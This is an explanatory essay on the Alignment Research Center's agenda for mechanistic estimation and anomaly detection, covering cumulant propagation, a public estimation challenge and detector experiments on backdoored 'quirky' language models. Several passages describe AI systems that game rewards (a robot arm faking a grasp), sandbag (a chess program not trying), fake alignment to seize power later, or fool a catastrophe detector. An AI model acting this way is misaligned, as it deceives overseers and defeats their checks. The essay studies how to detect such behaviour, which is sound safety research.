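In 2025, Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of success and reported that his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. Much of his doubt was about whether explanations can be found, even if they exist.

Matolcsi was most worried about what he called empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no one could derive those events by analyzing its weights. An explanation therefore has to take some facts about the training data as given. But if it can take any regular pattern as given, it can also take as given that "the model behaves well when asked to". Such an explanation would not distinguish a well-intentioned model from one that behaves well only to pass tests. He saw no principled way to draw the line.

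A second problem is how to divide the effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. A program searching for the best explanation might therefore use all its compute on physics that the model never learned, and never reach the facts relevant to safety. ARC hoped to design a loss function for explanations that would prevent this, but Matolcsi thought it had no good plan to do so.

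The search also has to start early in training. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers train them for specific tasks later. An explanation built during the first stage would have to be general enough to account for whatever the model did after the second. If a company kept retraining an old base model, ARC would have missed the start of its training. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC thought this could make the plan fail, and the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

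Hilton conceded in 2025 that any realistic application to alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities. He expected this problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, so he preferred to develop that notion first.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as regularities with no further explanation. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. An estimator given the rules of chess and the two players' programs should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces a player's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games.

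Only facts about outside data may be taken as given, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible. A tiny set of parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which behaviors deserve an explanation. ARC now aims for a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. The estimator would work out the endless unstructured detail in the model's behavior by computing for longer. He accepts that the problem of dividing effort remains for facts about the outside world, where ARC would like to learn roughly what the model has learned. The apples and the Moon are an example, and ARC has not yet tested its answer.

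These replies make the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by calling something an empirical regularity. Christiano acknowledges that they also make the plan more demanding.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC also needed a standard for deciding when an explanation is good enough. Since 2025 it has used random sampling as the benchmark.

The Alignment Research Center uses an example to show how knowing a model's structure can improve on sampling. A program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each separately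 and multiply the three estimates, which takes about 3 million runs.

Both figures are minimums. A million runs produce one example of a one-in-a-million event on average, and about 37% of the time they produce none. With 100 million runs for each condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total would still be only 300 million runs. However, the estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, a catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely than estimated.

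The matching sampling principle generalizes this idea. Let M be a type of model, such as a neural network of a certain shape, and let θ be its parameters. The model reads a context c and an input x. The estimator G receives θ, an explanation π, the context c and a tolerance ε, and it estimates the model's average output over random x. In its worst-case form, the principle states that every M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π of length at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε:

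- **Time.** G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model.
- **Accuracy.** On average over random contexts, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output.
- **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so sampling meets both conditions with N = 1/ε², or 10,000 runs for ε = 0.01.

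ARC includes the context because π could otherwise contain the correct average, and G could copy it. There are many possible contexts, so a short π cannot list all the answers and has to describe something that helps with most of them. ARC does not require accuracy in every context, because a context could contain an arbitrary program about which π contains no information.

Like the no-coincidence conjecture, this form of the principle claims only that a short text exists and gives no method for finding it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" form, in which every training algorithm must have a corresponding explaining algorithm. The explaining algorithm receives the same random seed, produces π, and has a running time at most proportional to that of the training algorithm. This makes Christiano's second bet much more precise. G does not have to check that π is true, because the accuracy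 condition applies to whatever the explaining algorithm produces.

Winer gives the average-case form: for any type of model and any precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random models of that type. The estimator needs no explanation of the model, because random weights contain no learned structure to explain. ARC has made most of its progress on this form.

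### What "mechanistic" excludes

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low average loss. An estimator also may not conclude that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples, even if it drew those samples from its own calculated description of an earlier layer. The rule applies to any object derived from the model, however complicated.

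Suppose a simple argument suggests that a model with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has accounted for only those 100 inputs and has no structural reason why the others would also give 1. If the model does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator should not return 1 until it has that explanation.

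By this standard, the estimate based on 3 million runs is not fully mechanistic, because it still uses sampling for each condition. ARC would ideally derive those three probabilities from structure too.

The rule is strict because ARC is worried about models that behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. Winer thinks of mechanistic analysis as breaking a "big, terrifying object" into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. Examining neurons one at a time would not be enough, since deception could arise from how they interact, so the pieces have to be independent as well as simple.

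ARC is optimistic that a method with this restriction could always do as well as sampling, reasoning that if a simple estimate is wrong by more than chance allows, some structure must be responsible. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits has an estimated average output of 0.5 and a true average of 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, π can include that fact.

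Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and that 49% of their 1,024 patterns happen to give 1. Then π can identify the ten bits, and G can run all 1,024 patterns. If G has time for only 512, it can run those and count each of the others as 1/2. The expected squared error is then about 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples.

The improvement here is only fourfold, because the explanation cannot predict the remaining patterns. ARC therefore asks only for matching sampling in general, although it expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have a lot of structure. In 2026, an OpenAI model refuted an ARC conjecture that was stronger than this.

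### From language models to random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already tried to beat sampling on trained language models. Its first empirical paper, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025. The task was to estimate how often a transformer's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular rare one, which ARC describes as a simple setting. Searching for inputs that produce the rare token worked best, but methods that analyzed the model's internal activity also beat naive sampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models, such as MLPs with random weights.

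Every network starts training with random weights, so a method that follows a model through training has to handle them. ARC's main method for random weights is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe how values vary, alone and together. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants capture relationships among three values that don't show up in any pair. For example, if X and Y are independent random signs (1 or -1) and Z = XY, every pair is uncorrelated, but XYZ is always 1, and the third-order cumulant is also 1. A normal distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

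Wu and colleagues propagate cumulants through a network layer by layer. Their second-order version, a form of covariance propagation, works as follows:

1. The inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so all their cumulants are known.
2. The means and covariances of the neurons' weighted sums follow exactly from those of the previous layer's outputs.
3. To pass a sum through the activation function, the algorithm treats it as normal and calculates the new mean and variance. If the sum has mean 0 and variance 1, its mean after ReLU is 0.399 and its variance is 0.341.
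4. For two different neurons, the algorithm multiplies their covariance by the average slope of the activation function at each. For ReLU and a mean of 0, that slope is 1/2. A covariance of 0.2 therefore becomes 0.05, while the correct value for two such normal sums is 0.053.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer and returns the estimated means of the outputs.

No input ever passes through the network. Higher-order versions also track groups of three or four values.

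Step 3 handles variances separately because the shortcut in step 4 is much worse for them. It would give 0.25 instead of 0.341. Covariances between different neurons are typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, so the shortcut's error for them shrinks as the network gets wider, but its error for variances does not. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment, along with a related correction for odd orders, the squared error of the final estimate stopped falling with width.

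With these corrections, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K in networks of fixed depth and large width n. Covariance propagation, the case K = 2, takes about as much compute as running the network on n samples, because it multiplies n × n matrices where a single run multiplies a matrix by a vector. Sampling with n runs has a squared error proportional to 1/n, so for the same compute, covariance propagation's squared error is smaller by a factor of about n, ignoring constants.

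Going to higher orders takes a lot of computation, since at width 256 there are already about 16.8 million third-order cumulants, counting repetitions. Wu and colleagues store them in a factorized form, as combinations of smaller tables, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the result. Their strongest theorem is that this version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and only when ε² is at most of order 1/n².

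### How much the method gained

A theorem about very wide networks does not guarantee anything at a particular width, so Wu and colleagues also ran experiments in May 2026. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get the correct answers. For ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms sometimes reached the same squared error as sampling with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that chooses the sample inputs more evenly, improved sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

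The advantage of the factorized algorithms shrank with depth. They outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight layers the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms' squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, and their experiments roughly fit this. The error of sampling does not increase with depth.

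For ARC's purposes, the results on rare events matter more than the average case. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. Their third-order algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling estimates a probability below 1/5,695 less accurately than guessing 0 does. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about one in 570,000. It still beat every alternative they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

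These rare events are easier to predict than a catastrophe might be. In a wide random network, the input to the last function is close to normally distributed, and the algorithm calculates how it departs from normal. A trained model might fail only when an input triggers one particular mechanism, and that mechanism may have little effect on the low-order cumulants.

The savings are in arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware. Wu and colleagues expect that more engineering could fix this.

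### Random products

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried the average-case principle on other problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers several problems in which the quantity to estimate is the average of a product of many random factors.

One example is to estimate, for k random directions, the probability that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer random ReLU network are active. Presuming independence gives 1/2^k, which is 1/4 for two directions. But if the two are 60 degrees apart, the true probability is 1/3.

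Multiplying out all the factors exactly would take exponential time, so ARC's algorithm alternates between two steps. The deduction step multiplies in one more factor exactly, and the projection step replaces the result with a simpler approximation. For random directions, the approximation is a polynomial of limited degree. The projection step uses the distribution of the later factors, but not the factors themselves, to calculate which parts of the current result will affect the final answer most on average, and it keeps those parts. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern. It calculates how one layer affects the next, then drops the cumulants that matter least relative to the computation they require.

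The approach can also estimate what fraction of assignments satisfy a random formula with three variables per clause. ARC reports that it roughly matches or outperforms sampling on these problems, up to logarithmic factors.

Success on the benchmark can mean very little. In 2025 ARC listed the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s among the problems it had solved, but it later noted that matching sampling on this problem is trivial. The permanent of an n × n matrix, divided by n!, is the average of n! products, each 1 or −1. These products are uncorrelated, so the mean square of their average is 1/n!, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a 20 × 20 matrix. Always guessing 0 is therefore more accurate than averaging 10¹⁵ sampled products. For matrices of 0s and 1s, where the problem is not trivial, ARC's algorithm is still well behind sampling.

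### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was confident that others could improve on its algorithms, especially for deep networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) opened the problem to the public in partnership with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer.

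AIcrowd's rules allow any method, including sampling, although ARC expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Entries score better if they have a lower squared error or, up to a limit, use less of their computing budget. AIcrowd planned prizes of $50,000 for the best score and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. The rules also encourage entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much progress AI can make on such a well-defined problem.

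| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 |

The best entries in the warm-up round seemed to be variants of ARC's third-order cumulant propagation, combined with trained networks that took the cumulant estimates as input. ARC then raised the depth to 32 layers, where it expected basic cumulant propagation to do badly. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture about error growth is right, the third-order method's squared error should be 512 times as large at 32 layers as at four. The budget in the 32-layer round was enough to run each network on about 65,000 random inputs.

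One successful Phase 1 entry ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs instead of propagating cumulants. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), by the participant skye_nygaard, describes how the set is chosen so that the average of any polynomial of degree five or less over its points exactly equals the average over the whole sphere. The entry also used faster matrix multiplication. Its score was 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference, and its squared error, without the credit for unused computation, was 2.7 times lower.

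This is a good result for the contest, but it is not a mechanistic estimate, because the points do not depend on the weights and the method assumes that the network behaves similarly elsewhere. The method would be no better than ordinary sampling at detecting a failure confined to a few inputs far from those points.

Participants published many descriptions of their methods. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) catalogues them, and its August update added fourteen new discussion topics. For the last round, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (AIcrowd, 2026) announced wider networks with half as many layers. Their ratio of depth to width is the same as in ARC's experiments with four-layer networks, which should suit cumulant propagation better.

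Sampling was still useful at this size. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that averaged two estimates, with 75% of the weight on a form of covariance propagation and 25% on a refined kind of sampling. If the two errors are unrelated, these weights are ideal when covariance propagation has a third of the squared error of sampling. The average then has 25% less squared error than covariance propagation alone. On 100 public test networks, the entry's score was 24.85% below its baseline.

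These scores come from public test networks, but the final ranking depends on running each team's chosen entry on new networks. AIcrowd planned to announce the results on October 1, 2026, but later extended the deadline for entries to October 17. In early December there was still no public sign of a final ranking.

### Trained networks

Even a perfect algorithm for random networks would leave the harder case of trained networks unsolved. In a trained network, the low-order cumulants are not always the largest, so ignoring the higher-order ones can make the estimate badly wrong. ARC suspects that an explanation could be used to choose which higher-order cumulants to track, and that the explanation could be updated at each training step.

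ARC's first serious attempt at this used networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Before its final activation, such a network computes a function close to a polynomial. In ARC's 2025 method, the explanation supplies the polynomial's coefficients, and ARC believed a program could learn them during training. The estimator must then calculate cumulants from the coefficients by summing an infinite series. ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for layers that were merely large.

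A more basic test is AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of the networks has only 432 parameters. The tasks involve no facts about the outside world, so they avoid the problem of empirical regularities. In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Hilton has described recent progress on these models as fairly marginal.

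A reader replied to Christiano that their own tool could already calculate the accuracy of AlgZoo models exactly from the weights. For the model with 432 parameters, the reader reported an accuracy of 0.953019 and said that sampling gave the same figure. An independent sample would need about 200 billion inputs to be reliable to six decimal places, so the match suggests that both figures came from the same sampled inputs. In that case, the calculation would not be mechanistic. The reader had not made the code public.

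Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if a single method could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks. Such a method would also give him hope that ARC could eventually handle models trained on real-world data.

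## What a resolution would mean for detecting anomalous behavior

ARC wants explanations of neural networks partly to tell when a model gets a good result for a bad reason. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman describes a robot arm that had to grasp a ball in view of a camera. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at a different angle would have revealed this, but Neyman thinks better oversight of this kind is far from guaranteed to be enough for much more advanced systems.

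Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output as anomalous when the explanation of the model's normal behavior does not account for it. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, describes the aim as detecting bad behavior without having to know exactly what it looks like.

### How the method works

Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it has learned. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show if the owner follows a given security plan. The owner wants a plan that keeps the diamond in the vault, but the cameras could also show a diamond if someone had tampered with them.

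The method has four steps:

1. Gather trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Use the model's weights to explain why it predicts a diamond in those cases. The explanation might be that the model keeps track of a solid object, which stays in place and reflects light into the cameras.
3. Give the model a new plan. Suppose it again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond.
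4. Work out how much of this prediction the explanation accounts for, and flag the plan if the answer is too little.

Suppose under the new plan a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the thief made a good copy, not because the diamond stayed in place. The original explanation doesn't apply, so the detector flags the plan even though the predicted pictures look perfect.

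The explanation has to come from the model's weights. Training rewarded the model for matching the camera footage, which also explains why it predicts a diamond, but that explanation applies equally when the footage is fake, so it can't distinguish real footage from fake.

Let f be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts a diamond. Let D be the trusted data and x* a new input. The detector has to estimate how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a strange plan may work through a familiar mechanism and an ordinary-looking plan may trigger a new one. *MAD Agenda*, a research proposal on the subject, also makes this distinction.

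### Dividing an explanation into reasons

A real explanation would have many parts. Suppose the explanation of why the diamond appears on camera contains four separate reasons:

| Reason the diamond appears on camera | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.5% |
| The alarm scares a thief away | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

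Tampering can be part of the explanation even if it never happened in the trusted cases, because the model may assign it a small probability. The detector has a limit, ε, on the total share of cases that bad reasons could account for, but no information about which reasons are bad. ARC calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the cases. The detector flags a new output if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

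With ε = 0.2%, tampering is the only reason a plausibly good set can leave out. If the diamond appears because of tampering, the other three reasons don't explain it, and the detector flags the plan. If it appears because the lock held, every plausibly good set includes that reason, and the plan passes.

The result depends heavily on ε. At 1%, a set could also leave out the alarm, so the detector would flag a harmless plan that relied on it. At 0.05%, no set could leave out tampering, so the detector would miss it. The owner needs a fairly good idea of how rare tampering is. In an extreme example from ARC, there are a billion equally common good reasons and ε is one in a billion, and the detector cannot distinguish any one of these reasons from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, since the owner could make ε smaller or ask for plans that rely on the usual reasons in their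 usual proportions.

The explanation also has to divide into general reasons, like the terms of a sum. If the reasons could be specific to individual cases, some set of them would always cover every case except the new one, and the detector would flag everything.

### Good plans that work in new ways

The problem is more serious if nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. If the model then finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a reason absent from the trusted cases, and the detector may rate this plan as anomalous as tampering. One commenter on Christiano's 2022 post thought that wanting to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

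ARC accepts that this would limit what an AI could do, although a model could still find superhuman plans that work through familiar mechanisms. For some purposes, flagging anything new for people to examine may also be enough. But ARC mainly hopes to use more than one sensor.

Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. The detector now has to explain why the camera and the plate agree, as well as what each of them shows. In the trusted cases they agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there, so every plausibly good explanation includes this connection. Two new cases then come out differently:

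- **A clever defense stops the thief.** To explain the camera's picture, the explanation has to include the defense, which keeps the diamond in place. The diamond's presence then explains why the sensors agree, and the plan passes.
- **The thief tampers with both sensors.** An explanation can include the effect of tampering on the camera and its effect on the plate, but leave out the fact that the thief coordinated the two. The trusted cases do not require that fact. The agreement remains unexplained, and the detector flags the plan.

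ARC set this idea aside until it had worked out what its explanations would look like, and how to divide them into parts.

### Tests on language models

The 2022 post also proposes tests that do not depend on a finished theory. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Normally, a small moving pattern called a glider passes one sensor and then, exactly 200 steps later, a second. The detector has to identify cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing.

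Another test uses backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For each input, the detector has to determine whether the backdoor caused the model's output. The test becomes much harder if the defender has to commit to a detection algorithm before an attacker chooses the backdoor. Christiano wrote that reliable success by the defender would be meaningful evidence that researchers can tell a model's mechanisms apart.

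Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the most detailed results on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on twelve sets of questions, including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes gives the right answer when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. A correct answer could therefore come from either mechanism, just as a picture of a diamond could come from a real diamond or from tampering.

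The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, which made detection easier, probably because the detectors could respond to the name itself.

Most of the detectors measured how far the model's internal activity on a new question was from its activity on the trusted questions. Others estimated how much the answer would change if parts of that activity were replaced. Each detector's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

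Averaged over the question sets, the best detector that learned from trusted cases alone scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. A detector that could also study the test questions, without being told which were anomalous, scored 0.936 and 0.791. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, mean of all detectors | Llama, mean of all detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
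| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the detectors' low scores on other tasks arose because the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no difference to detect. But Llama did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than guessing. The population test was unusually hard because the correct answers were all "true" on the easy questions and all "false" on the hard ones.

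When Johnston and colleagues looked only at questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, detection was about as good as before. On Mistral, one detector scored 0.841 on these questions and 0.807 on those where the answers differ. The detectors were therefore picking up more than wrong answers. But they may have been responding to the model's internal representation of the type of name, without identifying how the model reached its answer.

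An AUROC of 0.85 is far too low for detecting rare catastrophes. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC that raised false alarms on 1% of normal cases would catch only about 20% of anomalous ones. If one output in a million were dangerous, the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every dangerous output it caught. Combining detectors may not help much, because those based on internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need major improvements before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

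These detectors all looked for statistical outliers in the model's activity and didn't use a heuristic explanation of the model, so the results are only weak evidence of how well ARC's version would work. They do show that a detector can get useful information without a complete explanation.

AI developers have a growing need for such methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As a result, people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team, which once focused on fully understanding how networks work, now prioritizes research that can help with safety sooner, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

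### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended Matolcsi's critique to readers seeking to understand the objections to ARC's plans. One of the critique's three parts is about anomaly detection and mainly concerns false alarms. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault, the AI guarding the diamond shoots them down with its own swarm, and no trusted case involved nanobots. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a detector could count this defense as the usual reason for the diamond's safety while counting tampering as an unusual one.

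Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that something as outlandish as nanobots would probably cause a false alarm. He also expected one whenever a thief used an unfamiliar kind of drill. He admitted the disagreement was hard to make precise, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC's proposed solution builds on using several sensors. Suppose we delete half the actions in a plan and use the model to predict what the cameras would then show. Half of an honest plan may fail to protect the diamond, but all the cameras will then show that it is gone, whereas half of a tampering plan may alter what one camera shows and not another. A plan is therefore suspicious if carrying out only part of it would make the cameras show conflicting things.

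Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several ways for it to fail. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might not fool any camera, so the detector might miss it. An honest AI might have to defend the cameras against a thief's tampering. Half of its plan would protect only some of the cameras, so the detector would flag it. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

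Matolcsi also did not see how the proposal would use heuristic explanations. ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of physical actions, but the explanation for any successful plan includes the fact that gravity is constant. He had no idea what the model should predict if that fact were deleted.

ARC often studied a simpler problem called safe distillation, which avoids having to decide what counts as an anomaly. In this problem, a slow model T is trustworthy, and a fast model U has learned to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to be as fast as U, so it cannot run T each time. Matolcsi doubted that even this was feasible. If T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U is a neural network, U may have no parts that correspond to parts of T's search.

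Matolcsi's last objection concerns a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later. When it turns on its developers, it arguably does so for the same reason it behaved well, which is to gain power. Christiano's 2022 post suggests a reply. During training, the model's outputs vary because its beliefs about each case vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it turns on its developers, that decision changes, so a different mechanism is responsible for the variation. But Matolcsi points out that the model may have misbehaved in small, unnoticed ways during training, in which case its decision to be honest varied in the trusted data too.

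Hilton replied in 2025 that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most, though Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them. Hilton's hopes do not depend on anomaly detection, which he treats as a proof of concept that ARC can revise. He thinks a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks would probably be useful for something.

### Estimating the chance of failure instead

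In August 2026 Christiano described how explanations could reveal bad behavior without a separate test for anomalies. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader had asked how anyone would recognize that a chess program had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that the estimator would never report that the program was not trying, but it could estimate the program's chance of winning the current game. A good explanation has to capture how trying makes a win more likely, so the estimate would be lower in games where the program was not trying.

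The same approach would apply to an attempted takeover. If someone asked how likely an investigation of the incident was to find something horribly wrong, the estimate would rise sharply, though the estimator's output would not state that the model was trying to seize power. In the vault example, the owner could ask how likely someone opening the vault would be to find the diamond missing. If the thief had tampered only with the cameras, the answer would reveal the theft.

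Asking what an investigation would find fails if the investigation would be fooled too, for example by a perfect copy of the diamond. Christiano suggests asking what a large investigation would find if people first shut down all AI systems at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but that the approach would still be "far from bulletproof". Eventually researchers would have to ask about the causes of what they observe, as mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do.

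Another reader objected that no fact about a model's computation determines which differences matter to people. For example, Christiano's 2022 post describes replacing the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy as an anomaly, because the forces that normally hold the diamond's atoms in place did not keep them there. An owner who just wants a diamond might not care. An explanation could show that the mechanism had changed, but people would still have to decide whether the change was bad.

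### Why ARC calls anomaly detection optional

Hilton (2024) called mechanistic anomaly detection the most promising approach in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. By June 2026, Winer listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan. The rest of the plan is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that chance, and neither step requires sorting good reasons from bad ones.

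The Alignment Research Center described a simple version of this plan in 2025. A group of AI models serves as a catastrophe detector, which classifies each output as dangerous or not. One process looks for inputs on which the main model produces dangerous outputs, and another trains the model not to produce such outputs. The detector can be slow, because a good estimator would not have to run it on huge numbers of samples. However, a main model smarter than the detector might fool it.

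ARC still needs mechanistic anomaly detection because, according to Winer, a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and reward hacking, in which it gets a high score without doing what they wanted. But he cannot say how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC is concentrating on explaining why models get low loss.

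*MAD Agenda* proposes some concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. A conjecture that captured the whole idea would also have to define what it means for a model to succeed for the wrong reason.

### From the conjecture to a detector

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would support only the first part of this plan, the belief that explanations exist, and would not provide a detector.

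V could accept a footage-predicting model because it does not look like a random circuit, without determining why the model predicts a diamond. Dunbar and Aaronson describe their work on random neural networks as only a first step towards the networks used in practice.

The conjecture also does not provide a way to find the advice string. Winer expects that ARC will have to build explanations during training, because a finished network's structure could be as well hidden as an obfuscated program's. The explanation would incorporate each new thing the model learned. If the model learned to forge camera images in a way no human knew, the explanation available to the estimator would cover that method too. This would matter most for dangers that people could not recognize on their own.

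Anomaly detection also differs from the conjecture in its inputs. The conjecture's circuits take strings of bits, and anyone can list the possible strings. Real data depend on facts that no formula describes, such as how often people try to rob vaults and how they go about it. Winer thinks it is safe to learn such facts from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimized to fool anyone. The analysis of the model itself still has to be mechanistic.

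His simplest example is an input that follows a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever the input is above 3, which happens about 0.135% of the time. In 10,000 inputs we expect 13 or 14 failures, and an estimate from counting them would typically be off by about 27% of the true rate. If we instead use those inputs to estimate the mean, and then calculate the probability of an input above 3, the typical error is only about 3%. This works because we know the shape of the curve. If extreme inputs were more common than a bell curve predicts, the calculation could be badly wrong.

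The largest gap is probably between explaining a behavior and attributing a particular output to part of the explanation. V gives a single yes or no about a whole circuit, while a detector has to determine which reasons produced one output. The conjecture does not guarantee that an advice string can be divided into suitable reasons.

Property P also differs from the behavior a detector would monitor. A circuit with property P has no hits, so its explanation covers every relevant input and leaves no exceptions to flag. The model in the vault example usually predicts a diamond for a good reason and occasionally for a bad one. In 2022, ARC was working on attribution, starting with backdoors in models simple enough for covariance propagation to explain. This work could progress without a proof of the conjecture.

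### What each outcome would change

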